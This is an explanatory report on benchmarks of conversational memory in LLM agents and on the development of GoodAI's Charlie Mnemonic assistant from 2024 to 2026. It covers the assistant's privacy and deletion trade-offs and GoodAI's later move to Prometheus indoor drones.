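Researchers have since built other tests of conversational memory, with newer models. In *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026) introduced MemoryAgentBench, which feeds information to an agent piece by piece over many turns. It tests accurate retrieval, long-range understanding, selective forgetting and test-time learning (learning while in use). They tested plain long-context models, RAG systems and agents with more elaborate memory, and none mastered all four skills.

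BEAM, another of these benchmarks, has much longer conversations than GoodAI's. For *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues used language models to generate 100 conversations of 100,000 to 10 million tokens. Each conversation follows one user through a continuous story and comes with 20 questions that people have checked. The team compared three ways of answering them. The plain model reads as much of the conversation as fits in its context window, a simple RAG system retrieves five exchanges, and the team's system, LIGHT, combines retrieved exchanges, the most recent messages and a scratchpad.

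OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, which can read a million tokens, scored 0.239 out of 1 as a plain model at 100,000 tokens, 0.191 at one million and 0.109 at ten million. With LIGHT, it scored about 0.34 at the two shorter lengths and 0.23 at the longest. Plain Llama 4 Maverick, by contrast, did slightly better at one million tokens than at 100,000. LIGHT still beat the plain model at every length for all four models.

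This differs from GoodAI's experiment, in which plain Claude did best as long as the conversation fit in its context window. The models may explain part of the difference, because GPT-4.1-nano is a small, cheap model and Claude 3 Opus was among the best of its time. LIGHT's scratchpad may also contribute, since it can hold up to 30,000 tokens, more than the entire input of GoodAI's agents.

Tavakoli and colleagues also removed LIGHT's parts one at a time, an experiment GoodAI had not done with its own agents. At 100,000 tokens, removing retrieval made no difference because the scratchpad was enough. At ten million tokens, performance dropped by 8.5% without retrieval and by 3.7% without the scratchpad. The value of a scratchpad therefore seems to depend on length, which may be why GoodAI's early comparison of two agents was inconclusive.

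*Twists and Turns* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, November 2026) provides the most recent evidence. It tested memory of research and software projects in which people try an approach, abandon it and sometimes return to it. The benchmark has 2,018 questions about 224 synthetic conversations averaging 88,000 tokens. On their own, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reached 59.0% accuracy and Qwen-3.8 27B reached 58.4%. All nine retrieval and memory systems improved on this, but only by 0.2 to 5.6 percentage points. The team's own system, LExGraph, which links related parts of the conversation in a graph, improved accuracy the most.

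Memory saved tokens in GoodAI's benchmark, but here the memory systems used between 1.1 and 9.1 times as many tokens per question as the plain model, probably because the count includes building the memory. There was also much less to save, because the plain model rereads the conversation only about nine times here, once per question, whereas in GoodAI's benchmark it did so with every message.

Dai and colleagues also ran the shortest part of BEAM, where a plain model scored 0.396 and LExGraph scored 0.472. These are higher than the 2025 scores, although differences in grading could explain some of the improvement. So newer models still have trouble with long conversations, and memory systems still help, but the benefit is modest when the model can read the whole conversation.

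Neither benchmark builds on GoodAI's. Dai and colleagues do not cite the NeurIPS paper, and Tavakoli and colleagues leave it out of their summary of earlier benchmarks. Both teams used their own conversations, so their results can be used to check GoodAI's general conclusions but not its scores.

In *DynamicMem* (June 2026), Xie, Zhou and colleagues examined why memory systems fail. They generated 15 months of activity in 16 apps for each of ten invented users, about 2.2 million tokens per user. Five memory systems, all using GPT-5 mini to write the answers, had to reconstruct each user's current circumstances, habits and preferences. Their scores fell by 4.4 to 16.7 points between the first checkpoint, at three months, and the last, at fifteen. A language model reviewed a sample of the failures and judged that in more than 93% of them the memory system had supplied incomplete, irrelevant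 or ambiguous evidence. The study didn't test a model without a memory system, so it can't show whether the systems helped, but its results suggest that a better answering model alone would fix few of these errors.

It is also relevant to the problems GoodAI's agents had with outdated memories. A-Mem, one of the five systems, merges new information into existing notes. Its score on preferences that had just changed fell from 89% at the second checkpoint to 39% at the last. A simple RAG system, which keeps old and new statements side by side, fell from 85% to 59%. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to merging, which makes it harder to tell old facts from current ones. GoodAI's scratchpad, which the model rewrites as facts change, could have the same problem, although the vector database beside it still holds the original messages.

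## Charlie Mnemonic and GoodAI's later change of direction, 2024 to 2026

GoodAI also used its memory research in Charlie Mnemonic, an installable personal assistant that remembers what a user tells it across conversations. It published the assistant on 1 March 2024, between the first and second releases of the benchmark. *Introducing Charlie Mnemonic* (Alloin, Hovorka and colleagues, 2024) presented it as part of GoodAI's research on continual learning. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated the replies, and GoodAI supplied the memory system. The team aimed this version at enthusiasts and early adopters, and warned them of known bugs.

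Charlie ran on the user's own computer inside Docker, a program that packages software with everything it needs, and was used through a web browser. The first instructions covered only Windows, but the later product page, GoodAI's *Charlie Mnemonic*, adds Mac, Linux and the Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. GoodAI released the code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change or sell it as long as they keep the copyright notice. Add-ons let the model do things outside the chat, such as run Python code or control a drone, as GoodAI's agent had done in 2023. The code repository, GoodAI's *Charlie Mnemonic*, also lists spoken messages and user accounts.

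### From a taught instruction to an email

GoodAI says Charlie combines long-term, short-term and episodic memory, but does not define these terms in its announcement. In common usage, short-term memory is the recent conversation still in the model's input, and episodic memory is a record of particular events.

One of GoodAI's examples is an instruction to write emails differently to Anna than to John. Suppose the user tells Charlie to be informal with Anna and formal with John. GPT-4 replies, and the software stores the message and the reply. If an add-on has carried out an action, the software also stores the result, which GoodAI calls environmental feedback. The memory system then integrates the new entry with what it already holds. A summary about Anna might then combine her job, her current project and the tone the user prefers.

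Weeks later, the user asks for an email telling Anna that a delivery will be late. The software retrieves memories relevant to the request and adds them to GPT-4's input. Because these include the user's earlier instruction, the model writes an informal email, then passes it to the software that sends it. The instruction affects the email only if the software retrieves it, which should be easy here because both messages contain Anna's name.

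GoodAI's announcement opens with a screenshot of a similar case, in which Charlie writes an email using the user's name, the name of the user's boss and the status of current projects, all from earlier interactions. Alloin and colleagues do not explain how Charlie divides text, ranks memories or detects when a new message changes an old one. They credit the memory system to GoodAI but do not name the goodai-ltm library, so Charlie may run on different code from both the library and the benchmark agents.

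### Was Charlie first, and did it go beyond RAG?

GoodAI called Charlie the first personal assistant with long-term memory, though earlier systems also had such memory. GoodAI's own drone agent had it in August 2023. MemGPT followed in October 2023, and GoodAI had tested it on its own benchmark three weeks before Charlie's release. On 13 February 2024, OpenAI announced that it was testing a memory feature in ChatGPT with a small share of users.

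Charlie was therefore not the first language-model agent with long-term memory. Whether it was the first personal assistant with long-term memory depends on what counts as a personal assistant. MemGPT was mainly a method for managing an agent's memory, and most ChatGPT users did not yet have its new memory feature. Charlie combined lasting memory with email, add-ons and a browser interface in one free package, which was unusual in March 2024 but a much smaller achievement than the announcement's title suggests.

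GoodAI also claimed that Charlie's memory went beyond simple RAG. Alloin and colleagues write that new information in Charlie can modify earlier memories or build on them. Their example is a user who adds items to a shopping list over several weeks, then asks for the whole list or starts a new one. They describe a difference in how the system writes memories, but Charlie still has to retrieve memories before using them, as a RAG system does.

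Their note on storage complicates the claim, because they describe the store as immutable and say that it allows memories to grow and change but never deletes them. This probably means that the system keeps the original entry unchanged and adds the update beside it. If so, Charlie still has to tell the current shopping list from older ones. But keeping the originals has an advantage, since Xie and colleagues later found that merging notes made it harder to tell old facts from current ones.

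As evidence, GoodAI offered demonstration videos, including a simple comparison with ChatGPT, and pointed readers to its benchmark. The videos, like those of the drone agent, do not show how often the assistant succeeds. The benchmark had tested LTMAgent1 and LTMAgent2, not Charlie. Three weeks after Charlie's release, both agents scored much lower on shopping lists once the tests included requests to forget the previous list. Alloin and colleagues had used almost the same situation to illustrate what integrated memory could do.

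GoodAI said in March 2024 that it would publish benchmark results for Charlie, but the NeurIPS paper doesn't include any. The closest available evidence of Charlie's performance is the scores of the four agents with GoodAI's memory system. But nobody has established how much of that system Charlie shared, so those scores can't replace results for Charlie itself.

### Privacy, control and forgetting

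Privacy was one of GoodAI's main arguments for Charlie. Because the assistant ran locally, its memories were stored on the user's computer, but every prompt went to OpenAI's servers, where GPT-4 ran. Alloin and colleagues disclosed this and said a future version would use local models to reach "100% privacy".

Charlie's software adds relevant memories to what the user types before sending the prompt to the model. In the screenshot of the email, OpenAI would have received the boss's name and the status of the projects along with the user's request. Storing the memories locally meant that the user did not have to give a company the whole archive. But the company that ran the model still received the memories that Charlie used, and it received the most used ones most often.

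GoodAI also promised an assistant that would follow the user's wishes "without the influence of any other entity or us at GoodAI". With GPT-4 this was an aspiration, because OpenAI had trained the model and set its limits. The open-source licence let users change Charlie's code but not the model. The newer GPT-4 turbo's refusals to repeat personal information lowered the benchmark scores of GoodAI's agents and would also have made Charlie less useful.

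The ban on deletion was another design choice that limited the user's control. According to Alloin and colleagues, if a user told Charlie to stop doing something, it would stop, but the original memory would remain in storage. Keeping the memory is reasonable for an instruction such as "write to Anna informally", because the user may later want to know what the old rule was, but it is less suitable for a medical diagnosis that the user regrets mentioning. Anyone with access to the files could still read the diagnosis, and a later search could retrieve it and send it to OpenAI in a prompt. It was also uncertain whether Charlie would change its behaviour as promised, because GoodAI's benchmark agents often failed to apply requests to forget.

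### The updates of May, September and October 2024

The update of 22 May 2024 partly addressed both problems. According to GoodAI's *Major Charlie Mnemonic update released!* (2024), Charlie could now use Ollama, a program that runs language models on the user's own computer. PriNova, an outside contributor, wrote the feature. Users who ran a local model such as Llama 3, Mistral or Gemma no longer had to send their prompts to OpenAI. Local models probably gave weaker replies on ordinary computers, however. Llama 3 70B did well with GoodAI's memory system in the NeurIPS experiment, but a model of that size needs far more memory than most home computers have.

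The same update introduced a memory explorer, in which users could read, edit or delete memories. This departed from the rule against deletion that GoodAI had announced in March, at least for changes users made by hand. GoodAI marked the explorer as work in progress and did not say whether deleting a memory also removed its content from existing summaries.

Charlie also gained access to Gmail and Google Calendar. In one demonstration, it analysed and redrew a picture, retrieved the boss's name and address from memory, and sent an email and a calendar invitation. In another, GoodAI's staff taught it to extract frames from a video so that it could analyse them, the kind of skill the company wanted users to teach it. Users could now rewrite the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every message. One ready-made version turned Charlie into a "stoic mentor" for conversations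 about personal difficulties, which are sensitive material to keep in a permanent memory.

Access to email makes memory errors more serious. If Charlie retrieves an old address for the boss in a chat, the user may notice and correct it, but if Charlie emails that address, a stranger may receive private information. The next update, described in GoodAI's *Charlie Mnemonic Update 4* (4 September 2024), reduced this risk by adding a list of drafts and a confirmation window that appears before an email is sent. The window was on by default. The same release let Charlie process emails in bulk, which increased the number of messages a single mistake could affect.

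In September, GoodAI mainly added a search function for past conversations and the long-term store. Results appeared as the user typed, and users could click one to open the original message. The software could also rewrite a query to find messages that used different words. GoodAI presented the feature as a way to save time, but it also let users check what the assistant had stored. GoodAI also added support for Anthropic's models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These were remote models, so prompts still left the user's computer and privacy did not improve.

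On 16 October, Rosa (2024) announced Charlie's fifth update in *Charlie Mnemonic*. One new add-on had the model break a problem into steps and show them to the user. Another connected Charlie to a separate program, the Charlie Recall App, which regularly took screenshots of the user's desktop. The app extracted the text with GPT-4 and optical character recognition (OCR), software that converts pictures of text into text, and indexed it. Users could search the index by keyword or ask Charlie to search it during a conversation, for instance to find a web page without remembering when they had seen it.

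Until then, Charlie had stored mostly what the user chose to type, upload or connect. The Recall app collected whatever appeared on the desktop, which could include passwords, bank statements and messages from people who had never agreed to take part. Rosa did not specify how the app divided the work between GPT-4 and OCR, but GPT-4 could process only what the app sent to OpenAI, so some of the screen's contents had to leave the computer. This exposed much more data than in March, even though GoodAI had added local models to the assistant five months earlier. Rosa's announcement does not discuss how users could exclude programs or delete screenshots.

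### After October 2024

The October announcement is the newest post GoodAI lists under Charlie's name, and in it the company promised further updates. None of GoodAI's later posts, from April 2025 to August 2026, is about the assistant. The company does not appear to have announced the end of the project, and others can still continue it under the open-source licence.

Money may have played a part. In March 2024, Alloin and colleagues wrote that further development depended on Charlie becoming profitable. They planned a commercial version, a mobile app, and a cloud service with end-to-end encrypted memory, which would have let people use Charlie on several devices. GoodAI announced none of these in its May, September or October updates. By then ChatGPT, which needed no installation, also had a memory feature. GoodAI has not explained its silence, so this is only a plausible guess.

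Rosa's biographies show the change more directly. The one below his October 2024 post lists long-term memory systems and Charlie among his main interests, along with Groundstation, GoodAI's software for drones. A newer one on his blog mentions games, autonomous agents and swarms of drones, but neither Charlie nor long-term memory. GoodAI was working on both drones and long-term memory in 2024, so the change was not sudden.

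GoodAI added long-term memory for the characters in its game AI People in December 2024. It filed a March 2025 update under the same subject, although that update consisted mainly of bug fixes and technical improvements. On 30 April 2025, the company closed the game to players indefinitely. GoodAI's *AI People Entered the Closed Phase* (2025) explains that the team wanted to reconsider the game after feedback from players and internal tests, and describes the project as "very much alive".

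GoodAI's most visible project since then has been Prometheus, which aims to build drones that fly indoors without a pilot or satellite navigation. GoodAI's *Prometheus* (2025), dated 20 November, reports that four engineers built two prototype drones and a charging dock in four months. Each drone maps its surroundings as it flies, a technique called simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), and uses the map to avoid collisions. A language model interprets a general order, such as to search the second floor for people, and chooses the next action. GoodAI decided to turn the project into a separate business, GoodAI Swarm Robotics, and began looking for a chief executive.

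*Prometheus* (GoodAI, 2026) describes an April 2026 test in which a drone entered a building through a window, flew through smoke and narrow corridors, and came out again while a person directed it with a few mouse clicks. In June, GoodAI (2026) announced a second prototype and invited fire brigades and industrial firms to try it. These are again demonstrations without a published success rate.

The project's main web page, GoodAI's *Prometheus*, advertises swarms in which each drone carries its own language model. But according to the roadmap further down the page, the working prototype uses a model in the cloud to control one real drone, and coordinates several drones only in simulation. Onboard models are planned for the last stage. GoodAI also lists short flights, glass, reflective surfaces and heavy smoke as current problems. Depending on the cloud matters more for these drones than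 it did for Charlie, because a burning building or a collapsed tunnel may have no connection.

Like Charlie, Prometheus uses a language model to turn a person's request into actions by other software. GoodAI traces the project to its work on language-model agents, groups of agents, spatial reasoning, simulation and autonomous control, and does not mention long-term memory. The drones build maps, which GoodAI wants them to share and to save after a mission, but these record rooms and obstacles rather than what a user has said. GoodAI's staff taught the drone agent of 2023 commands and place names in conversation, but the company has not described doing this with Prometheus.

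Rosa's essay *The Society of AI Persons*, which GoodAI published on 14 August 2026, proposes that humans and AI should develop together to make civilisation more resilient. GoodAI files it under policy and society, not under its research on long-term memory.
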